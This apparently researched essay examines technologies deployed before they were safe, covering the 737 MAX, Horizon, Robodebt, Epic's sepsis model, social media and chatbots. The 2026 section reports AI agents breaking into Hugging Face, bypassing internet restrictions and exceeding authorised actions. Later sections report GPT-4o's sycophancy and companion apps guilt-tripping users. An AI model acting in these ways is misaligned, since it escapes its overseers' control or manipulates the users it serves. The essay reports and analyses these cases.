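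*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem the "unilateralist's curse". It resembles the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's worth. One of the paper's historical examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced them, but in 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin released a dozen or two, expecting them to do little harm and provide some hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

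The 65 per cent figure depends on the errors being independent. If all ten organisations relied on the same safety study, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of deployment would be 10 per cent. Real developers read much of the same research but also run their own tests, so the actual chance is probably between the two figures.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence or, if they can't, demand a larger expected benefit before acting alone. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that fully rational people would do something like this anyway. A decision to release matters only if everyone else has held back, and their restraint is itself a sign that the technology may be harmful. But if this persuaded everyone never to act, restraint would no longer be evidence of harm. The post therefore works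 out an equilibrium in which people act on a favourable impression only some of the time. With 15 people whose impressions are right 75 per cent of the time, each should act on a favourable impression about 15 per cent of the time. This reduces the chance that somebody releases a harmful technology from about 99 per cent to about 43 per cent. A majority vote would reduce it to below 2 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If a beneficial technology needs approval from ten independent authorities, each with a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will block it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay critical of the idea, also points out that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg concede that history does not clearly support their advice to conform.

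### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from Airbus, its main competitor. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its short-haul airliner with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. In July 2011 American Airlines, a major Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets, and the next month Boeing launched the MAX instead, putting new engines on a design from the 1960s. The MAX entered service in 2017, more than a year after the A320neo.

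The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose back down when a sensor showed that the aircraft was at too steep an angle to the airflow. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, and a false reading could trigger it repeatedly.

Boeing's customers wanted an aircraft that their existing 737 pilots could fly without costly simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the 737 MAX required it. Boeing therefore had a reason to present MCAS as a minor change, and it persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to leave the system out of the pilots' manual. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, reports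 that Boeing also argued that the system's success in the KC-46 military tanker was enough evidence that it was safe. But the MAX version had important differences, and nobody told the pilots about them.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A false sensor reading had triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down. An FAA analysis soon afterwards estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false reading triggered MCAS, killing 157. Regulators around the world then grounded the fleet, which remained out of service in the United States for 20 months.

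Indonesian investigators attributed the first crash partly to reliance on a single sensor, information missing from the manuals and a badly calibrated replacement sensor. In September 2020 the transport committee of the US House of Representatives blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness among its managers and very poor oversight by the FAA. The committee also described pressure to compete with Airbus, and conflicts of interest that arose because the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees.

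The MAX clearly meets the delay test. Before it returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the angle became too steep, and the FAA required simulator training. Boeing and the FAA could have made these changes before the first passenger flight. Competition with Airbus helps explain why Boeing avoided anything that might have led to extra training, but it doesn't fully explain the decision to rely on one sensor. The crashes cost Boeing far more than a safer design would have, so its managers misjudged the risk as well as trading safety for speed.

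### Rushing and the suppression of bad news

Kroll and colleagues find similar pressures behind other disasters. Before the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Soviet leaders demanded faster construction of nuclear power plants, and the industry ignored known design flaws. On the night of the accident, operators delayed a safety test for hours so that the reactor could keep powering factories that had to meet end-of-quarter production quotas. The late shift then ran the test without recognising how dangerous the conditions had become. The US Navy lost the submarine *Scorpion* after cutting safety work from an overhaul to return it to service sooner.

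Organisations can also discourage people from reporting problems. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal stress test showed that rising interest rates would endanger the bank's bond holdings. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, it collapsed after selling bonds at a loss.

In AI development, Kroll and colleagues see the same problems in companies that reward staff for releases and growth, give safety reviewers no power to stop a launch, and ship trial versions that customers come to rely on as infrastructure. Hiring an internal critic may not help. In experiments on group decisions, people who played devil's advocate had little effect when their colleagues knew they didn't really disagree. A few engineers sincerely and repeatedly warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in the cold in 1986, but they had no power to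 prevent the launch, and the shuttle exploded.

These comparisons are useful, but *Unsafe at any AUC* does not measure how common such practices are among AI developers. It also draws on organisations that had disasters. Plenty of organisations work to tight deadlines without a disaster, so the cases cannot show how much a rushed schedule raises the risk.

### AI companies in 2026

The behaviour of AI companies in 2026 partly supports and partly contradicts the race account. In February Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the race model's prediction that, when capabilities are public, the leading team's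 precautions depend on the size of its lead.

Later in the year, however, companies held back without waiting for their rivals. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions during training, and the company announced a broader pause affecting its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

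OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Such decisions are hard to explain with a simple race model, in which a company that slows down simply loses to a rival. Fudenberg and Koh's model can explain them better, because a company whose own systems escape its control has a strong selfish reason to stop. But the pauses at OpenAI followed incidents, so they are weaker evidence that companies will slow down before anything goes wrong.

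On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of other American AI companies soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. The executives' support would make sense if their companies feel trapped in a race and want a rule that slows everyone, even if they won't slow down alone. But companies already ahead might also want such a rule because it would protect them from new competitors, as some critics have warned.

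On 29 September six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, argues that it will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from moving faster. In his model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls by much less.

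Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of competition so that the companies in his model would choose the assumed racing speed. The figures are therefore not independent evidence that companies are racing, and the model is more useful for comparing policies once one accepts that there is a race. A stronger test of the race account would be whether a company holds back a finished model for many months while a competitor sells a comparable one. GPT-6.1 Astra could become such a case, but in early October 2026 only about a week had passed since the news that OpenAI had shelved it.

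## Institutions that rely on systems that do not work as claimed

An institution's own procedures can turn an occasional software error into a serious injustice. The institution adopts a system without good evidence that it works, often under the same deadlines and cost pressures that lead developers to release early. Staff begin to treat the system's output as fact, and managers then cut the jobs or procedures that used to catch errors, often because the institution bought the system to make those savings. Anyone harmed by an error has to prove that the system was wrong, usually without the records that would show the fault. Few errors are then corrected, and managers can mistake the lack of corrections for accuracy.

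### The Post Office Horizon system

The British Post Office contracts most of its branches to postmasters, who run them as small businesses. In September 1999 it began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, and by early 2002 every branch used it. Horizon calculated from a branch's transactions how much cash and stock the branch should hold, and staff compared that figure with their own count. If their count was lower, the branch had a shortfall, and the Post Office generally demanded the money from the postmaster.

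The Post Office's Horizon accounting software sometimes showed shortfalls when no money was missing. In October 2015 a postmistress at Dalmellington in Scotland was recording a transfer of £8,000 in cash to an outreach branch. The confirmation screen did not close, so she kept pressing the key, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The outreach branch then appeared to be £24,000 short, because Horizon showed that it had received £32,000.

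Some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the launch that Horizon could produce false losses and gains, according to the first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report (2025). The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, also knew or should have known. Postmasters began complaining almost as soon as they received the system. The Post Office nevertheless maintained for years what Williams calls "the fiction that its data was always accurate".

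In 2005 the Post Office also abolished local suspense accounts, which had given postmasters some protection by letting them set aside a disputed amount while somebody looked into it. After that, a postmaster had to pay the shortfall or accept it as a debt before starting the next accounting period, and could then dispute it only by ringing a helpline.

A system can be right almost all the time and still lead to many false accusations. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts once a month, and one balance in 10,000 shows a large shortfall that isn't real. That makes about 14 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 14, half of the large shortfalls are false. Horizon's overall reliability was therefore weak evidence against any particular postmaster.

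### How the courts treated Horizon's data

The Post Office brought its own prosecutions in England and Wales, and between 2000 and 2013 it relied on Horizon data to prove that money was missing. The law had just become more favourable to such evidence because Parliament, in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, had repealed section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. Courts now presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, a rule that SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) traces to the 1999 Act.

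The common law presumption is "rebuttable", as the barrister Stephen Mason notes in a submission to the government, *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (Mason, 2025). But a defendant needs evidence of a fault to rebut it, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked repeatedly for more Horizon data before her trial in 2010 and did not get what she needed. The jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant.

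Many other defendants pleaded guilty without testing the evidence. Williams thinks it very likely that prosecutors often charged people with both theft and false accounting, and he has little doubt that lawyers advised many to plead guilty to false accounting. A theft conviction would probably have meant immediate prison, while pleading guilty to false accounting usually offered a good chance of avoiding it. These guilty pleas then made Horizon look more reliable than it was.

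Williams estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people on the basis of Horizon evidence. Another 50 to 60 were prosecuted but not convicted, and the Post Office suspended thousands of postmasters over apparent shortfalls. Families attribute 13 suicides to the scandal. Williams could not definitively establish whether the scandal caused these deaths, but he considers it a real possibility.

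About 555 claimants eventually proved the fault through a group action. The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money fighting the case, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. In 2019 the High Court accepted the claimants' main arguments, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. Public anger grew after a television drama in January 2024, and that May Parliament passed a law quashing the remaining eligible convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

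By October 2025, officials had identified 611 people with at least one conviction quashed by that Act, according to a summary of the Business and Trade Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Victims* (2026). Many had several convictions quashed, and the Ministry of Justice's *Quashed convictions management information* (2025) lists more than 2,100 in England and Wales. Scotland passed its own law, and the Scottish Government's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation* (2026) records that officials had identified 64 convictions quashed under it by February 2026.

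By 30 September 2026 more than 14,000 claimants had received about £1,731 million in redress. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that 87 per cent of claims have been settled. The largest scheme, for people held liable for false shortfalls, still had 1,326 claims under assessment at the end of July, according to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). The scheme for people with quashed convictions had settled 505 of 535 full claims. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) criticises the process as slow and adversarial, and blames the Post Office's approach more than its lawyers.

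Police were waiting for the rest of the inquiry's report before recommending any charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, which gave September 2026 as the earliest possible publication date.

The government has also reconsidered the legal presumption, and the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on it. But restoring the old rule might not be enough. The *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* describes both the presumption and the old rule as outdated, because the justice system now uses AI tools whose outputs are probabilities. Showing that such a tool was "working properly" would not show that its answer was right in a particular case.

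### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began as a pilot in 2015, was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It compared the earnings that recipients had to report every fortnight with annual income figures from the tax office, and asked recipients to explain any difference. If they did not supply payslips or other details, the scheme typically spread the annual figure evenly across the year and calculated a debt from the result.

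Under a simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. Suppose a woman is out of work for 13 fortnights of a year and correctly receives A$550 in each. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns A$2,000 in each of the other 13.

Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. On that income, her benefit would have been 550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$100. The calculation therefore treats A$450 of each payment as an overpayment, which creates a debt of A$5,850 over 13 payments. The debt would have been genuine if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and reported nothing. The annual total is the same in both cases, so no one can tell from it whether a claimant was honest.

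Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined about 20,000 cases a year and could ask employers for pay records. The automated scheme sent up to 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to find the records themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years before. Its savings depended on this change, because checking each case by hand would have required far more staff.

In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the scheme's use of income averaging was inconsistent with social security law, but the proposal that went to cabinet did not make the problem clear. Holmes found that officials later avoided or withheld legal advice that might have stopped the scheme, and she referred some individuals for possible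 civil or criminal action. When it approved a class-action settlement in 2021, the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is easier to treat when doctors catch it early. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, developed a model that calculated a patient's risk of sepsis from data already in the record, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Because the model was proprietary, outside researchers had published little about how well it worked.

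*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on records from the University of Michigan's hospital. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic's documentation reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found 0.63.

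At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays. These included only 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33 per cent, and the model missed the other 1,709. About 12 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess roughly eight patients to find one case. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, the group for whom an alert would have been most useful.

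Epic objected that the study had not included the local tuning it expected hospitals to do. The study also covered only one health system, and other hospitals have had better results. In a randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) found that staff who saw the model's alerts gave antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the control group. The alerts went to both pharmacists and doctors, so the result reflects the department's workflow as well as the accuracy of the score.

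Epic revised the model in 2022, changing its definition of sepsis and advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) suggests why estimates of the original version's accuracy had varied. The model's AUC was 0.87 using scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 using only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model may partly have been detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis.

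### The assumption that systems work

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that debates about AI ethics often ask whether a system is fair, respects privacy or gives its owner too much power without first asking whether it does its job. If it doesn't, there may be no benefit to weigh against those harms, and making the system fairer could simply spread its errors more evenly.

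Raji and colleagues sort failures by their source. Some systems attempt an impossible task, such as reading criminality from a face. Others have faults in their design or construction, break down in conditions their developers did not foresee, or never had the abilities their sellers advertised. The researchers want regulators to demand evidence that a product works, and point out that consumer protection and product liability law already offer ways to do so.

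In *Two Failure Modes of Emerging Technologies*, Karpf similarly criticizes warnings that AI will soon become overwhelmingly powerful. He worries more that institutions will build unreliable tools into systems people depend on. He says an automated system that identifies suspects should, at a minimum, make fewer errors than the system it replaces. The Horizon case suggests that this standard is too weak on its own, because a system with fewer errors can still do more harm if nobody can correct them.

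Both arguments leave room for other questions about AI, since even an accurate face-recognition system could help a government persecute its opponents. Raji and colleagues also draw their examples from reported failures, which can't be used to estimate what share of deployed systems don't work. And whether a system works isn't always a yes-or-no question, since Epic's model performed differently from one hospital to another.

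### Would waiting have helped?

Better technology might not have prevented the harm from Horizon and Robodebt, because managers, officials and lawyers made the most damaging decisions about them. The delay test has a different result in each case.

Delaying Horizon's launch would have reduced the number of false accusations without ending them. Fujitsu could have fixed some of the faults its staff knew about, but probably not all of them. The version introduced in 2010 also produced false shortfalls, and Williams doubts whether its 2017 successor is as robust as he had assumed. Capture, an older program that some branches used from 1992, was probably faulty too, according to Lloyd in *Post Office scandal*.

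Missing safeguards are also a form of immaturity, and Horizon more plausibly passes the test on that ground. With independent investigators, access to the error logs and a way to suspend disputed debts, most false shortfalls could have remained accounting disputes. These safeguards required no technical breakthrough, but the Post Office did not create them during more than a decade of complaints. Delaying the launch would have helped only if somebody had made it conditional on having them in place.

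Waiting for the technology to mature would have done little to prevent the harm from Robodebt. The computer did the calculation it was supposed to do, and averaging earnings would have been just as wrong ten years later. Better data could have helped with new claims, because Australian employers began reporting each pay run to the tax office from 2018, which made it possible to check earnings without averaging them. But that would have replaced the faulty method, and it could not have supplied the missing details for earlier years. The government also already had legal advice against the scheme, so its main problem was not a lack of knowledge.

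The sepsis model is the clearest case of premature deployment, although the harm it did is the least certain. Each hospital could have measured its accuracy on stored records before showing anyone an alert. Wong and colleagues did this with less than eleven months of records, but they did not measure whether patients fared worse because of the model. Doctors were still looking for sepsis themselves, so a missed alert could have left a patient no worse off than without the model, unless staff had come to rely on it.

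## Consumer products adopted before their effects on people are known

Horizon and the sepsis model did harm by giving wrong answers. A consumer product can also do harm while working as intended, because its makers may not know how regular use affects people's moods, skills or relationships. Drug companies have to run trials before selling a drug, but Facebook and OpenAI could launch without any. Most of the evidence about social media and chatbots therefore comes from people already using them. Once nearly everyone uses a product, researchers also struggle to find non-users to compare them with.

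### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

People who use social media heavily may be more depressed because of it, but depression could also lead people to spend more time online, and a break-up could cause both. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, addressed this problem by using Facebook's gradual spread across colleges. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. In between, it added colleges in batches and accepted only people with a college email address, partly because its servers could not have handled everyone at once. By September 2005, about 85 per cent of students at colleges with access had a profile.

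Braghieri and colleagues matched Facebook's launch dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey conducted between 2000 and 2008. They used a method called difference in differences. Suppose a score for poor mental health rises by 3 points at a college that gets Facebook and by 1 point at a college still waiting for it. They would attribute 1 point of the rise to whatever was affecting students everywhere, such as a weaker job market, and the other 2 points to Facebook. Permanent differences between the colleges don't affect the estimate, because the method compares each college with its own past. But it assumes that both scores would have changed by the same amount without Facebook, which economists call the parallel trends assumption.

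On average, Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.15), about 22 per cent of the effect of losing a job. By the paper's conversion to a standard depression questionnaire, the share of students with depression rose from 25 to 27 per cent. The effect grew with longer exposure and was larger among students who might compare themselves unfavourably with their peers, such as those who lived off campus and missed more of the social life they could now see online.

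The paper also estimates that Facebook could account for about 24 per cent of the rise in severe depression among college students between 2000 and 2019. This figure is much less reliable, because it depends on the assumption that Facebook's effect stayed the same for 15 years, even though the site and its competitors changed almost completely in that time.

The parallel trends assumption is the study's main weakness, as Eckles (2023) argues in *thefacebook and mental health trends*. (Eckles had previously worked for Facebook and Twitter.) The first colleges to get Facebook were elite universities such as Harvard, while the last group included many community colleges. Students in the first group already had worse mental health, and the gap was about as large as the effect under study. Mental health among students who differ this much may well have followed different trends even without Facebook.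 Excluding the first group reduces the estimate to 0.059 (standard error 0.040), which is not statistically significant. Excluding the last group also makes the result non-significant.

Braghieri and colleagues replied that the first group had used Facebook the longest and may have been more vulnerable, so leaving it out could hide a real effect. They found no clear sign that the groups were diverging before Facebook arrived, although Eckles points out that the estimates were too imprecise to rule out divergence. A separate analysis compared students at the same college who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time, and does not require parallel trends across colleges. Eckles did not examine that analysis, and considers the study's general approach more promising than most research on the subject.

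The study's results apply to college students and to an early version of Facebook, which had no general photo sharing and no feed of content, so they cannot show what TikTok does to a 13-year-old. The study appeared 18 years after Facebook's launch, although the colleges had been collecting the survey data all along. Facebook's gradual expansion resembled an experiment, but the company had commercial and technical reasons for it, and a slower expansion would have protected students only if somebody had been checking the results.

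### The dispute over the size of the effect

Many researchers doubt that social media explains much of the decline in American teenagers' mental health since about 2012. A 2019 study of more than 350,000 adolescents found that digital technology use explained only 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being, about the same as eating potatoes, according to Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media*. Ingram, in *Social media and teen mental health*, describes University of Manchester research in which time spent on social media did not predict later emotional problems in girls or boys.

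Official bodies have also disagreed. The US National Academies concluded that social media could both harm and help adolescents, but that existing research did not show it changing their health at the population level. The US Surgeon General called for tighter limits on children's access, partly because nobody had shown that the platforms were safe enough. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, compared these two reports with a third from the American Psychological Association and found that less than 1 per cent of their sources overlapped. They note that long-term studies generally find small or mixed effects, and that journals' preference for positive results may exaggerate even those.

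Experiments have produced small effects too. Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) compared people who deactivated Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 US election with people who did so for only one week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations in the six-week Facebook group and by 0.041 in the six-week Instagram group. The Instagram result was not statistically significant after a correction for testing several outcomes (Reason, 2025).

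An effect that explains little of the variation among individuals can still be worth worrying about. If half of a large group suffered an average decline of 0.085 standard deviations, the size of the Facebook estimate, the difference between the two halves would explain only about 0.2 per cent of the variation. Yet that decline could mean two more depressed students in every hundred. The 0.4 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that social media is harmless. It is also weak evidence of harm, because it is a correlation.

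The experiments may also not measure the effects that worry parents. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, notes that most trials ask existing users to quit for a few weeks while their friends carry on. Critics worry about years of use that starts in childhood and spreads to nearly everyone. A teenager who quits alone may still have friends who spend the evening on their phones, and she may keep comparing herself with others, a habit she picked up online. Trials that randomly assigned whole schools or groups of friends could capture more of these effects than trials of individuals.

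Small experimental results could coexist with a large overall harm for the reason Felton gives, but that doesn't show the harm exists. Some of the Facebook evidence suggests otherwise. The effect of Facebook's arrival on severe depression, which includes any effect of other students' use, was 0.07 standard deviations. An earlier experiment in which individuals left Facebook found a similar effect of 0.09 on feeling depressed. If other students' use did much additional harm, the first figure should have been larger, although Braghieri and colleagues caution that the two studies differ in many ways.

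The effect of keeping teenagers off social media is similarly uncertain. According to Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam*, the psychologist Candice Odgers objects that no study has tested whether removing social media improves their mental health. She expects bans to push teenagers towards less regulated parts of the internet, and would rather tax the platforms to pay for school counsellors and youth services.

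### Why people use products they wish did not exist

People who use TikTok every day might prefer having it only as long as everybody else has it too. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, using online experiments with more than 1,000 American college students.

The researchers first asked how much they would have to pay a student to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. They then asked the students to imagine that all the other participating students at their university had also been asked to deactivate, and the averages fell to $39 and $37. Finally, they asked how much each student would pay, or would have to be paid, for all the participants, including that student, to leave together. On average, TikTok users were willing to pay $24 for this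 and Instagram users $6. About 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users placed a negative value on the platform's existence.

The preferences are consistent, as a little notation shows. Let u(1, X) be the value to a student of using a free platform when a share X of other students use it, and u(0, X) the value of staying off it. Set the value of a world without the platform at zero. A student is in a trap when both of these are true:

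u(1, X) > u(0, X) and u(1, X) < 0

A student can be better off joining a platform that others use, even if she would be better off still without the platform existing at all. On average, using TikTok was worth −$24, which was $55 more than staying off it while others used it. Staying off was therefore worth about −$79. Quitting alone would increase a student's loss from $24 to $79, so she keeps the app.

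When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users why they stayed on a platform they would rather not have, the most common reason was fear of missing out. The researchers also ran the experiment with navigation apps, which people have less reason to use because their friends do. Students clearly valued having those apps exist, so their answers about TikTok don't simply reflect how the questions were asked or a general dislike of technology companies.

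The dollar figures come from a selected group. Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part in a possible deactivation, and the main analysis covered 371 and 235 users respectively. People who could not bear to leave a platform may have refused. Among Instagram users who refused, 39 per cent still said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 per cent of those who agreed. On average, students thought there was about a 45 per cent chance that the researchers would carry out the large Instagram deactivation, so some may not have taken the question very seriously. The study also measures what students want, not how the platforms affect their health.

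Even so, the experiment casts doubt on the common argument that a popular product must be good for its users. It also suggests that a company can attract users by making life worse for people who stay away. A later summary, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), recommends regulating design features that do this, such as those that sharpen the divide between people with and without accounts. These traps also make timing important, because before most students had joined TikTok, one who disliked it could have stayed away without losing much.

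### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbot companies can change a product for hundreds of millions of people within days. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, excessively flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time (Neowin, *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*).

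OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of each user, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. But people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

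Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, with generally good results, and gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify flattery as the problem. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company had to weigh the favourable results against the testers' unease, and it released the update.

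The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured whether people liked the model's answers, and giving too much weight to that in training had caused the problem. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had realised that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could withdraw the update this quickly because the model runs on its own servers.

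The update easily passes the delay test. OpenAI could have written a test for flattery before the release, and has since added one to its checks. It also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good. But this account comes from the company and includes no estimate of how many people acted on bad advice during those few days. If a user quit a job or stopped taking medication because of the model's approving replies, restoring the old model could not undo that decision.

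### Chatbots and loneliness

A chatbot that is available at any hour could relieve loneliness or deepen it. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites evidence that chatbots can help isolated people feel heard, but also that heavy and emotionally dependent use can displace human contact, especially among people who already have little support. Most of this research cannot easily separate cause from effect, because lonely people have more reason to seek out a chatbot.

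In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people either to talk to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play word games every day for three weeks. On average, the chatbot made no significant difference to their social health or relationships. A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the chatbot, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the field. These results count against the idea that a companion chatbot is quickly harmful or habit-forming for the average person. But a trial of this size would miss a severe reaction in one user in a thousand, and people assigned to a chatbot may not become as attached as people who choose one.

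A larger trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), assigned participants to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. By the end they were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether the chatbots caused either change, and the paper mentions holidays and the season as possible explanations. Participants who used their chatbot more tended to become more emotionally dependent on it. But they decided for themselves how much to use it, so this finding, like those of ordinary surveys, cannot establish that heavier use caused the dependence.

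Evidence from people who choose their own chatbots is more worrying but harder to interpret. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes a study by Zhang and colleagues in which users valued the emotional support and the chance to rehearse social situations. The study also compared the writing of users and similar non-users, and found that several kinds of distress became more common in the users' writing. Because people were not randomly assigned to use a chatbot, some of that increase could reflect whatever had led them to seek a companion.

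Companies' incentives add to the concern. The same review of companion chatbots cites an audit of six major apps, which found that five responded to users' goodbyes with tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something by leaving. In an experiment, these tactics kept people talking longer. As with the GPT-4o update, a company that judged its product by how much people used it could mistake a harmful feature for a successful one.

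### Learning and professional skill

People can also get better at a task with AI while getting worse at it without AI. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. In maths lessons, some classes practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints, and others with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised marks on the practice problems by 48 per cent, and the tutoring version by 127 per cent.

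The students then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, apparently because many had used it to get answers, yet they did not think they had learned less. Those who had used the tutoring version did about as well as the students without AI. The researchers tested students at one school soon after a few lessons, so the results provide little evidence about years of use. But a school that judged the ordinary chatbot by practice marks would have adopted a tool that set students back, when a better design was already possible.

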